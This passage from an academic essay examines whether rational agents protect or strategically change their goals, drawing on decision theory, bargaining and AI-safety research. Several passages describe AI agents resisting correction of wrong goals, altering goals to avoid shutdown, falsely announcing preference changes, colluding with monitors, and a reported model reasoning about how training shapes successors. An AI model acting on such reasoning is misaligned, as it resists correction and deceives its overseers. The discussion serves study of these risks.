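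The proof also assumes that u depends only on what happens and not on the agent's preferences, which is false for an agent that wants to become compassionate. It assumes that storing preferences uses no resources, and that an unchanged agent will rank its options later as it ranks them today.

Present bias violates this last assumption. If someone will abandon today's plan as its date approaches, losing the bias before then would benefit them by today's standards, even if nobody else ever found out.

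Finally, the proof treats choosing preferences and choosing acts as separate decisions. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it gives her the sole goal of pressing the right button, and pressing the right button restores her original goal. With ten presses, she will press the left button five times if she lets her goals change each time, but she can never press it if she protects her original goal.

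### What the formal results assume

Computer scientists have proved similar results for artificial agents. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that acts on its environment in a series of steps. With each action, the agent can also replace its utility function or its policy, which is the rule it uses to choose actions.

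Whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it judges a change to that goal. Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it rewrite its goal so that every outcome counts as a perfect success. If it judges the future by whatever goal it will have then, it makes the change. If it judges by its present goal but doesn't foresee that the change will affect its play, it is indifferent and may make the change by accident. If it judges by its present goal and foresees the effect, it leaves the goal alone, because its later self would have no reason to win.

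Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent with both this foresight and this standard of judgement will make only harmless changes, even if it can rewrite itself at any time. Some changes may still be useful, such as one that makes its calculations faster. But the result also means that if designers give the agent the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct it.

The theorem assumes that an agent's self-modifications cannot affect what it observes next. Everitt and colleagues call this "mainly a technical assumption", which is reasonable if nothing outside the agent can see its internal workings. But the assumption fails when a buyer can see how patient the seller is and sets a price accordingly. The result covers every observation the agent might make, so an agent that met the theorem's assumptions would never turn itself into a seller who refuses 20.

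In this model, an agent can also announce a change without making it. The environment reacts to the announcement and cannot check whether it is true. An agent that benefits from saying it is patient can therefore say so and keep its old preferences.

Hibbard (2011) made this restriction more explicit in an earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions*. He proved that an agent will not modify itself if the environment cannot read or write its program and the agent changes only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed the second condition, so their agent may choose arbitrarily between equally good options without doing any harm as judged by its original goal. Neither result applies when others can read the agent's preferences and respond to them.

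### Is a discount factor part of an agent's goal?

Bostrom's argument is about final goals, and a discount factor may not be part of one. Suppose two machines want only paperclips, but one has a yearly δ of 0.9 and the other 0.25. They seem to have the same goal and to differ only in how much they value later paperclips relative to earlier ones. If so, a machine could become more patient without changing its final goal, and Bostrom's claim would not cover the seller.

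But the two machines would make different choices even if they agreed on all the facts. If someone offers them 100 paperclips now or 200 in a year, the patient machine waits, because the 200 are worth 180 to it today. The impatient machine values them at only 50, so it takes the 100. If it became patient before choosing, it would wait for the 200, which it now considers the worse option. This kind of loss gives an agent reason to protect its goals.

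The formal models treat the discount factor as separate from the utility function, but their conclusions apply to both. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the utility function gives a value to each step, and a discount factor determines how much later steps count. The agent can't change this factor directly, but it could switch to a policy that would be best for a more patient agent. The theorem implies that it won't if that policy would do worse under the agent's original discounting. Hibbard explicitly concludes that an agent will not modify "its utility function or temporal discount".

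Hibbard's proof requires a constant discount factor. This matters because an agent could keep its time preference the same in two ways. It could go on discounting by the same amount for each length of delay, or it could keep the relative weights it now gives to particular dates. These are equivalent for an exponential discounter, but a present-biased agent has to choose between them, because today's weights will not match its preferences when the dates arrive.

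An exponential discounter has as much reason to protect its discount factor as any other part of what it wants. So an agent that makes itself more patient to get a better price is a real exception to goal-content integrity, whether or not we call patience a goal.

### When other agents are watching

Miller and colleagues start from a situation that the formal results exclude, in which other agents are deciding how to treat a machine. They give three conditions that probably account for most cases in which it would want to change its utility function:

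1. It expects to do better, by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, but will usually hold only when the other two do.

The first condition raises the question of why the machine doesn't keep its goals and just behave differently. Miller and colleagues answer that changing its goals can itself be part of the best behaviour. Their clearest example is a villain who can scan your brain and will destroy everything you care about unless your preferences change. Acting differently won't help because the villain can see what you prefer, so your best option, judged by your present preferences, is to give them up.

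Bostrom describes a case where an agent could act differently instead of changing its goals. Some agents treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt a generous goal because this would be evidence that the others had done so too. But it could get the same result by acting generously each time, because nobody needs to inspect its preferences.

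Miller and colleagues' paper opens with a story in which programmers are considering whether to switch off a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Suppose the machine has a 10 percent chance of staying on if it keeps that goal, and would then make 1,000 paperclips. If it visibly changes its goal to give equal weight to the programmers' wishes, its chance of staying on rises to 90 percent, but it would make only 500. Changing its goal therefore raises the expected number of paperclips from 100 to 450.

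A machine might even benefit from giving its enemies a way to hurt it. In another example, a machine expects to meet hostile agents, so it visibly adopts a strong dislike of green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to harm it, which serves its original goal.

How much a machine changes its discount factor depends on its rivals. If it is by far the most powerful agent in its environment, it has little need to influence anyone. Its discount factor then affects only its own projects, like the farmer's decision about when to cut timber, so the machine has no strategic reason to change it.

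If a few other agents are powerful enough to matter, Miller and colleagues expect the machine to change its goals in some ways. Being able to change may create pressure to do so. They imagine a spell that visibly forces whoever casts it to tell the truth. Once such a spell exists, anyone who doesn't cast it before a trial or a first date looks dishonest. Similarly, others may distrust a machine that could make itself honest but hasn't.

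But honesty can leave a machine worse off. Suppose a machine is defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong, destroy it if it knows the castle is weak, and only raid the fields if it can't tell. An honest machine would announce a strong castle, so its silence would reveal a weak one. If the machine loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 20 when the fields are raided, a machine known to be honest loses 50 on average. A machine known to lie loses only 20, because the attacker can never tell whether the castle is strong and so only raids the fields.

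The most extreme changes occur in what Miller and colleagues call a hyper-competitive environment. Many machines with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive. Even a slight disadvantage is fatal, and the machines don't cooperate to limit the competition. Suppose each machine gives a fraction p of the weight in its utility function to goals that win favourable treatment from others, and the rest to its original goals. If a higher p brings more resources, every machine has to keep up with the others, and p rises towards 1.

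The survivors may end up with almost the same goals, though Miller and colleagues stress that they may not. For example, an aggressive machine may do well against passive ones but badly against other aggressive ones, so the two kinds could coexist. The machines might also agree to limit p. They could detect some cheating, because a change of goals brings no advantage unless others can see it. But a machine might show its new goals to only one neighbour.

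This kind of competition could also favour patient machines. Suppose a sacrifice now would secure a machine an output of 100 a year forever, starting next year. A machine with a δ of 0.9 would give up as much as 900 for this, but one with a δ of 0.25 would give up only about 33. Impatient machines would therefore refuse many sacrifices they needed to make to survive. The survivors would tend to be patient even if none had chosen to become patient.

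### What happens after the change

Before the seller makes herself patient, she wants the change to last until the sale and then wear off. Once she is patient, she has a reason to stop it from wearing off. Suppose she expects to choose between 40 now and 50 in a year. If her patience wears off, she will take the 40, although by her new standards the 50 is worth 45. She would therefore pay up to 5 to stay patient, even though losing her patience would be worth 27.5 by her original standards. Bostrom's argument now applies to her new preference.

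The machine in Miller and colleagues' story faces the same conflict. It suspects that its past self hid a program that will one day restore its old goals, so it uses considerable computing power to look for it. Other agents also fear such a program, so they trust the machine less. The search and the loss of trust both reduce the benefit of changing its goals.

An agent judges each change to its preferences by the preferences it has at the time, so a series of changes it approves can end in the opposite of its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximiser. To make the alliance binding, both change their preferences to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, which they expect to increase the number of each.

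They then meet a more powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. War would leave them with 60 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks, while giving in would produce 200 thumbtacks and no paperclips. With equal weights, war is worth 60 and giving in is worth 100, so they give in. The original paperclip maximiser now wants to destroy paperclips, although it agreed to both changes.

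A similar thing could happen to the seller after she raises her δ to 0.9. Suppose a business partner offers her an investment that costs 30 now and returns 60 in a year, but accepts only people with a δ of at least 0.99. With her δ at 0.9, she values the 60 at 54, so she gains 24 by becoming even more patient and investing. By her original discounting, the 60 is worth 15, so she loses 15.

Miller and colleagues suggest that, as a safeguard, a machine changing its utility function could also give itself a strong aversion to any later change that would make it worse off by the original one. If it did this every time, it would make only changes that left it no worse off by any of its past utility functions. The paperclip maximiser would then refuse the second change and fight, because 60 paperclips are better than none.

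The safeguard allows a machine to give up most of its original goals. In a hyper-competitive environment, a machine that refuses to adapt won't survive to make more paperclips. A machine that wants paperclips would therefore accept a utility function that gives them very little weight, but probably not one that gives them none.

Allies may want a machine's new goals protected rather than its old ones. A thumbtack maximiser that has joined forces with a paperclip maximiser wants to know that its partner will go on valuing thumbtacks. The partner's new goals are less reassuring if its old preferences can easily lead it to change again. A machine therefore gains less from changing its goals the more it does to stay free to change them again.

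### Is there a general reason to protect goals at all?

Some critics question Bostrom's argument even for agents that have no one to influence. Gallow tests it by imagining a superintelligent agent that chooses rationally but has random desires, so each possible way the world could turn out gets a random value. Gallow then asks whether some choices are more likely than others when we know nothing about what the agent wants.

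Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires, as Bostrom expected, and also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards having more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as survival or acquiring resources.

These biases may be small, since an agent is biased towards one of two options if it is even 51 percent likely to choose it. Gallow concludes that the biases at best weakly support Bostrom's wider claim that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe. Random desires may also be a poor model of what real machines would want. Gallow assumes them for the sake of argument, but thinks it fair to object that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to perform that task than to want something arbitrary.

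Gallow also points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Most people could achieve more of their aims if they were billionaires, but few try to become one, because they would have to give up too much and would probably fail. Similarly, the seller may prefer to keep her original δ if everything else is equal, but it isn't equal when keeping δ leaves her 39 worse off.

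Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) make a more fundamental objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality, or taking suitable means to one's ends, does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is irrational in this sense if it has a goal and fails to take the means that goal requires. But an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so its later failure to pursue it isn't irrational.

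Southan and colleagues consider whether moral beliefs could supply the missing reason. An agent that thinks it would be wrong to do something may have a reason not to turn itself into an agent that will do it. But Bostrom's argument is supposed to work whether or not there are moral facts, so Southan and colleagues say its defenders can't rely on them.

One reply is that an agent can make the mistake before its goal changes. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips can take a pill at noon that will make it want thumbtacks instead from one o'clock. At noon it still wants paperclips and can foresee that the pill will reduce the number it makes. If it cares about the total number of paperclips, taking the pill is a bad choice by the goal it has at noon.

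This reply works only if the agent uses its present goal to judge the whole future. Everitt and colleagues build this into the agent that protects its goals, and show that agents without this feature may not protect theirs. So the dispute is partly about whether instrumental rationality includes this concern for the future or whether the concern is an additional fact about what an agent wants. Even if Southan and colleagues are right, designers might build machines with this concern.

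Their objection also doesn't remove the strategic reason to change. If the seller can get the higher price by becoming patient, has no better way to get it, and still refuses, she keeps her goal but fails to take a means to it. This would be irrational in the sense that Southan and colleagues accept.

There is some evidence that current AI models reason about protecting their goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), from the safety lab Apollo Research, reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions in training might shape later models. For example, it may reason that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. The model appears to think it is protecting the goals its developers intended, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This is not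 evidence of strategic goal change, because the model is considering how to keep its goals, not how others would respond if it adopted different ones.

### Refutation, exception or the same reasoning?

The seller doesn't refute goal-content integrity, because Bostrom claims only that keeping one's goals is useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. He also says that the presence of powerful rivals complicates such reasons for keeping goals "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The seller would refute the stronger claim that every rational agent always keeps its goals, but even many agents that gain by changing their goals can't refute a claim about what is usually true.

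Miller and colleagues direct their examples mainly against a strong form of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, rather than against goal-content integrity. The thesis is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, and in the strong form this is true in every environment. Miller and colleagues object that a more intelligent machine will better understand how to influence others by changing its goals, so in some environments its intelligence will affect which goals it ends up with. They accept a weaker form, in which each combination of intelligence and goal is possible in some environment.

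We could instead accurately treat strategic changes as one of the exceptions on Bostrom's list, since he and Omohundro both described them. But a list doesn't explain what the exceptions have in common, and it may make them seem rare. Omohundro thought they were rare, while Miller and colleagues expect a vast number of them.

On the most informative reading, the same reasoning leads agents to protect their goals in some situations and change them in others. In both cases, the agent asks which future preferences would best serve its present ones. If nobody responds to its preferences, keeping them is usually best. If others do respond, the agent has to compare the benefit of better treatment with the loss from acting on different preferences later, and Bostrom's argument includes only the loss.

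This reading makes goal-content integrity less useful for predicting what an agent will do. To predict whether a rational agent will keep its goals, we also need to know who can see its preferences and whether it needs their cooperation. Changing preferences that others can't see usually brings no strategic advantage, so secretive agents should mostly keep their goals. An agent that can bind itself in a way that sacrifices less should also keep its goals.

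These cases also give little reason to expect that machines will become safe by changing their goals. Häggström (2020), in *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy*, quotes the paper's statement that nothing in it weakens the arguments about the risks of AGI. A machine with dangerous goals might adopt safer ones while people could still switch it off. But if it became powerful enough before anyone made it change, it would have no reason to.

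## Can the advantage be had without changing one's goals?

Suppose Ann and Ben both have a yearly δ of 0.9 and are about to divide 100 by exchanging rapid offers. Each would get 50. If Ann visibly raises her δ to 0.98, she gets about 84, a gain of 34. But suppose the change is permanent, and every year someone offers her a project that costs 100 and returns 105 a year later. At her old δ she would have turned it down, because 105 in a year was worth only 94.5 to her. Now she values it at 102.9 and accepts. By her original preferences, she loses 5.5 each time.

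If this goes on forever, the losses add up to 5.5/(1 − 0.9) = 55 at her original δ, much more than she gained. She comes out ahead only if she returns to her old δ within about nine years, because losses from the first nine projects total 33.7 and the tenth takes the total past 34. She would also have to arrange the return in advance, because once she is patient she won't want to change back.

A delegate with a δ of 0.98 would win her the same 84, and she could still judge the projects by her own δ. Even if the delegate charged 5, she would be better off than if she changed her own δ, which would make her lose 5.5 on the first project alone.

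### Other ways to hold out

Ann could also make waiting easier. A strike fund does this until it runs out. Credit can do more, because it lets an impatient person exchange future money for money now. The seller in the opening example values the 60 she could get in a year at only 15. If a bank will lend against it at 10 percent, she can borrow 54.5 today and repay the loan with the 60. She would then refuse an offer of 54 without bluffing, even though her time preference has not changed.

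Credit could even make Ann's projects worthwhile. If she can borrow at 2 percent against the 105, she gets 102.9 now for a project that costs 100. But lenders need to be confident of repayment, and Ann has only the hope of doing well in a negotiation, while the seller has a customer who will pay her 60. And someone who really discounts as heavily as the seller has probably already borrowed as much as lenders will allow.

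A delegate needs a mandate narrow enough not to affect the principal's other decisions, but if it is too narrow, the other side can negotiate the remaining terms with the principal. Suppose the seller's delegate controls only the price. The buyer can agree to 54 and then negotiate the payment date directly with the seller, who will give up a lot to be paid early. As earlier examples showed, the buyer must also be able to see that the delegate is patient, and the seller must stand to lose by stepping in.

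The seller could instead penalise herself for backing down, like Schelling's house buyer. If she bets 39 that she won't accept less than 54, accepting 20 would leave her worse off than waiting. But the bet doesn't adjust to new circumstances. If her other customer withdraws, she will still refuse 20 and end up with nothing, whereas a patient delegate would accept. She may also be able to get out of the bet. The other party to it gets nothing if she refuses 20, so both would gain if she paid 2 to cancel the bet. She would then take the 20 and keep 18, which is better than the 15 that waiting is worth to her.

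With a reputation for refusing low offers, she wouldn't need anyone to enforce a bet. Suppose she makes one sale a year, and buyers pay her 54 as long as she has never accepted less, but only 15 once she has. If this year's buyer offers 53, accepting gains her 38 today and costs her 39 in every later year. With a δ of 0.25, those later losses are worth only 13 to her now, so she accepts, and the reputation never forms. She would refuse only if her δ were at least about 0.5. The people who would gain most from seeming patient are therefore the least able to build a reputation for it, unless they bargain often. If she made a sale every month, she could build one even with a yearly δ of 0.25, which is about 0.89 a month.

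### Programs that read each other

Some commitments depend on what someone else has committed to. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of ordinary contracts, in which each party agrees to perform only if the other does. Another example is a shop's promise to match its competitors' prices. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the others, so each does best to charge the monopoly price.

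Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, applied this idea to computer programs that act for people and can read each other's text. Programs give Ann and Ben another way out of the dilemma in which each hires a delegate and keeps 45 cents instead of 50. Suppose both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, bargain in person. Otherwise, hire a delegate.*

The programs match, so both bargain in person and get 50. If Ben submits a different program, Ann's program hires a delegate, and he gets 45 if he hires one too or 17 if he doesn't. So he has no reason to change his program, and neither does Ann. Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

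Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support any feasible outcome in which everyone gets at least as much as they could secure if the others tried to minimize their payoff. The seller can always secure 15 by waiting, and the buyer can always secure 0 by not buying. Any price between 15 and 80 is therefore possible in a program equilibrium. The seller could get 54, or even 79, without becoming more patient, but she could equally well get only 15.

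Comparing texts is also fragile, because two programs that behave identically don't match if one contains an extra space. A program can instead look for a proof of how the other will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Earlier researchers showed that two copies of this program cooperate, rather than each waiting for the other to go first, as long as they can search through long enough proofs.

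Language models can now write such programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) finds that their code analyses an opponent's program and adapts to it. But someone still has to run the programs and make sure nobody overrides them, so a program needs the same protection from interference as a human delegate.

### Choosing a policy instead of a preference

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that a rational agent does not need a delegate or a program. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. If other people can predict the agent, their predictions depend on the same function, so the agent should take those predictions into account.

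One of their cases is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if he predicts they will pay him on arrival. Once in town, the hitchhiker gains nothing by paying. Someone who considers only what their act will cause from then on would not pay, so a perceptive driver would leave them in the desert. An agent that follows functional decision theory pays, because being the kind of agent that pays gets it a ride. Under updateless decision theory, a related approach, an agent follows whichever complete policy would have been best to choose at the outset.

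A seller who reasoned this way would decide how to respond to low offers knowing that the buyer will predict her response. Refusing them brings a better price, so she refuses, without changing her δ of 0.25. If the buyer offers 20 anyway, she still refuses, though she would rather have the 20 than wait. Parfit would call that refusal irrational, and so would Gauthier on his later view. Defenders of the theory reply that such agents do better overall.

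But a policy has no natural limit. A patient seller will accept 54 because that is what waiting is worth to her. A seller who can choose any policy might refuse everything below 79. A buyer who reasons the same way might refuse to pay more than 16, so there would be no sale. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes the same danger in its 2026 research agenda. Two systems that can't yet see each other's choices might each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of the same resource. Each could promise to give way if the demands are incompatible, but the other could exploit that promise by demanding more.

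The agenda leaves open whether agents with an updateless decision theory need commitments in the usual sense, but it treats a resolution to follow the theory as a commitment. On that view, a seller who adopts the theory to get a better price has still bound herself. She has changed how she decides, but her goals are the same.

### Others still have to recognise the policy

The buyer will pay 54 only if he can tell that the seller would refuse less. Anyone can claim to follow such a policy, just as anyone can claim to be patient. In Bostrom's example of the generous goal, acting as if one had the goal is enough because the other agents reason the same way. But the buyer is not a copy of the seller, so he needs other evidence.

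Duclaux and colleagues study how much the programs need to know about each other. In their model, each program receives only a belief about which program it faces. If the belief contains no information about the actual opponent, the players are back in the ordinary game and the advantage disappears. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation when successful programs spread through a population. They worry that AI systems meant to check one another might use such knowledge to collude.

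For software, policies and preferences may be about equally easy to verify. A buyer who can inspect a machine's code to find its δ can probably also find a rule to refuse anything below 54. If he can only test the machine's behavior, he may learn its δ from many choices between earlier and later payments but miss a rule that applies only to a single negotiation.

### Giving threats a harmless target

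Threats create a further problem because people sometimes carry them out. An extorter who didn't notice the shopkeeper's lower δ could still destroy her stock. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

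Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives an example in which Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand money by threatening to kill her. She makes herself care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

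Suppose the shopkeeper, with a δ of 0.9, gives in to four out of five threats, paying 60 each time, and refuses the fifth, losing stock worth 90 to her today. Each threat costs her 66 on average. If extorters threatened something harmless and she responded as before, the average would fall to 48, and they would collect just as much.

Baumann thinks it is important that a surrogate goal leave threats as attractive as before. If it made them less profitable, threateners would have reason to punish anyone who adopted one, and they would target the original goals. If it made them more profitable, people would make more threats. This balance is hard to maintain, since the price of platinum may change. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other side.

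The new goal should also rarely matter in ordinary life, which is why Baumann chose something that doesn't occur naturally. And it must be separate from the old one, because if Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both at once by threatening to kill her.

Alice has to convince Bob that she has changed. This is easier before the change, because once she dreads platinum spheres, she has good reason to keep that secret. She may also want to remove the new goal, or protect it with another surrogate goal. Baumann suggests that she could prevent this by making herself want to keep her new goals. An agent with an updateless decision theory would avoid these problems, since it could take threats about the sphere seriously as a matter of policy without caring about spheres.

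Experiments with language models suggest that this kind of policy is feasible. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) constructed 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person a model is acting for. For example, a competitor might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking that person's business. In another version of each scenario, the threat was to burn the same amount of money. The researchers wanted the model to give in to both threats equally often.

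Telling a model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats worked poorly. Training it further on its own responses to ordinary threats worked much better, and so did a method with three separate prompts. The first has the model check whether anyone is threatening to burn money. If so, the second has it rewrite this as an ordinary threat, and the third has it respond to the rewritten version. The third prompt omits the original threat, so the model doesn't need a new goal.

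The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects. When money was at risk of burning but nobody had made a threat, the method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 for the extra training. The experiments used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and let them only give in or refuse. They also tested only the target of the threat, but in practice the threatener would have to believe that the target responds this way.

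### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea. In its example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it or hold back. Each commission will raise an army, because an unarmed country invites invasion. If both demand the desert, there will be a war.

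The countries could publicly instruct their commissions to raise no army, but to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The table shows the payoffs.

| | Both demand | One demands | Neither demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| With armies | −3 each | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Without armies, as instructed | −3 each | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 1 each |
| Without armies, in reality | 1 each | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 1 each |

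The first two rows are the same, so the commissions should make the same choices as before. But if both demand the desert, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, a change certain to leave nobody worse off, however the delegates would have played the original game. For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, they have a one-in-sixteen chance of clashing, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The countries can see that the change helps without knowing these odds. But each must make its instruction conditional on the other giving the same one, or one of them could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

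Two parties may fail to agree on a compromise, even if that seems simpler than changing their goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why this can happen in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both expect to win, neither will see a compromise as an improvement, and each has reason to claim to expect a win even if they don't.

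In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's scheme, the players agree what they will do and pay each other after each possible result, then choose between symbolic moves. In one version of Chicken, such an agreement moves every payoff halfway towards 5. Each driver gets −2 instead of −9 in a crash, a driver who swerves alone gets 3 instead of 1, and the winner still gets 5. Because this halves every difference between payoffs, the drivers have no reason to play differently. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that pays according to the result, such improvements exist in almost any game where the players' interests are not completely opposed.

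None of this would raise the seller's price to 54. A safe Pareto improvement makes failure less harmful but doesn't change either side's demands, so it can only partly replace the shopkeeper's impatience and can't replace the seller's patience at all.

Even leaving the demands unchanged is difficult. Once extorters threaten only a surrogate goal, the shopkeeper would like her agent to refuse every demand, which would save her the remaining 48. But if extorters expected this, they would go back to threatening her stock. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls for further work on how an agent can show that it isn't demanding more because conflict has become safer. One possible answer is to adopt the surrogate goal before making any other decisions about bargaining, so that whoever makes the later decisions really wants to avoid the harmless threats.

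Oesterheld has also pointed out a gap in the argument. A safe Pareto improvement is better than a particular default, but a third plan may be better still. For example, a country that expected the other to give way might prefer to order its commission to always demand the desert. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) tries to avoid relying on a default. It describes programs that bargain as they otherwise would, but switch to an outcome better for both sides if they would have clashed. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards this as progress, but notes that the results depend on what agents believe about those who refuse to take part. Agents must also be able to verify how the others would have behaved in different circumstances.

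Protecting an AI system's goals too strictly could rule out these methods. The agenda gives the example of developers who forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war left no humans to ask, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult anyone.

### When a real change is still the best choice

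Whether it is better to change one's goals or hire a delegate can depend on how often one bargains. If Ann faces someone like Ben every year, becoming permanently patient gains her 34 a year and costs her 5.5 on the project. A delegate who charged more than 5.5 per negotiation would cost her more than changing herself. An agent that only negotiates might lose nothing by changing.

Actually changing one's goals is also useful when nobody can enforce the alternatives, because a seller who has become patient no longer wants to accept 20. Other people may find it easier to recognise a lasting trait, such as a central banker's dislike of inflation, than a resolution to behave differently on one occasion.

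Finally, other people sometimes want more from an agent than a particular action, as the villain in Miller and colleagues' example does. Allies may also want an agent to share their goals, because no contract or policy can anticipate every decision. If a paperclip maximiser promises to make a fixed number of thumbtacks, it has no reason to make more when a cheaper method becomes available. If it comes to value thumbtacks for their own sake, it will look for cheaper methods on its own.
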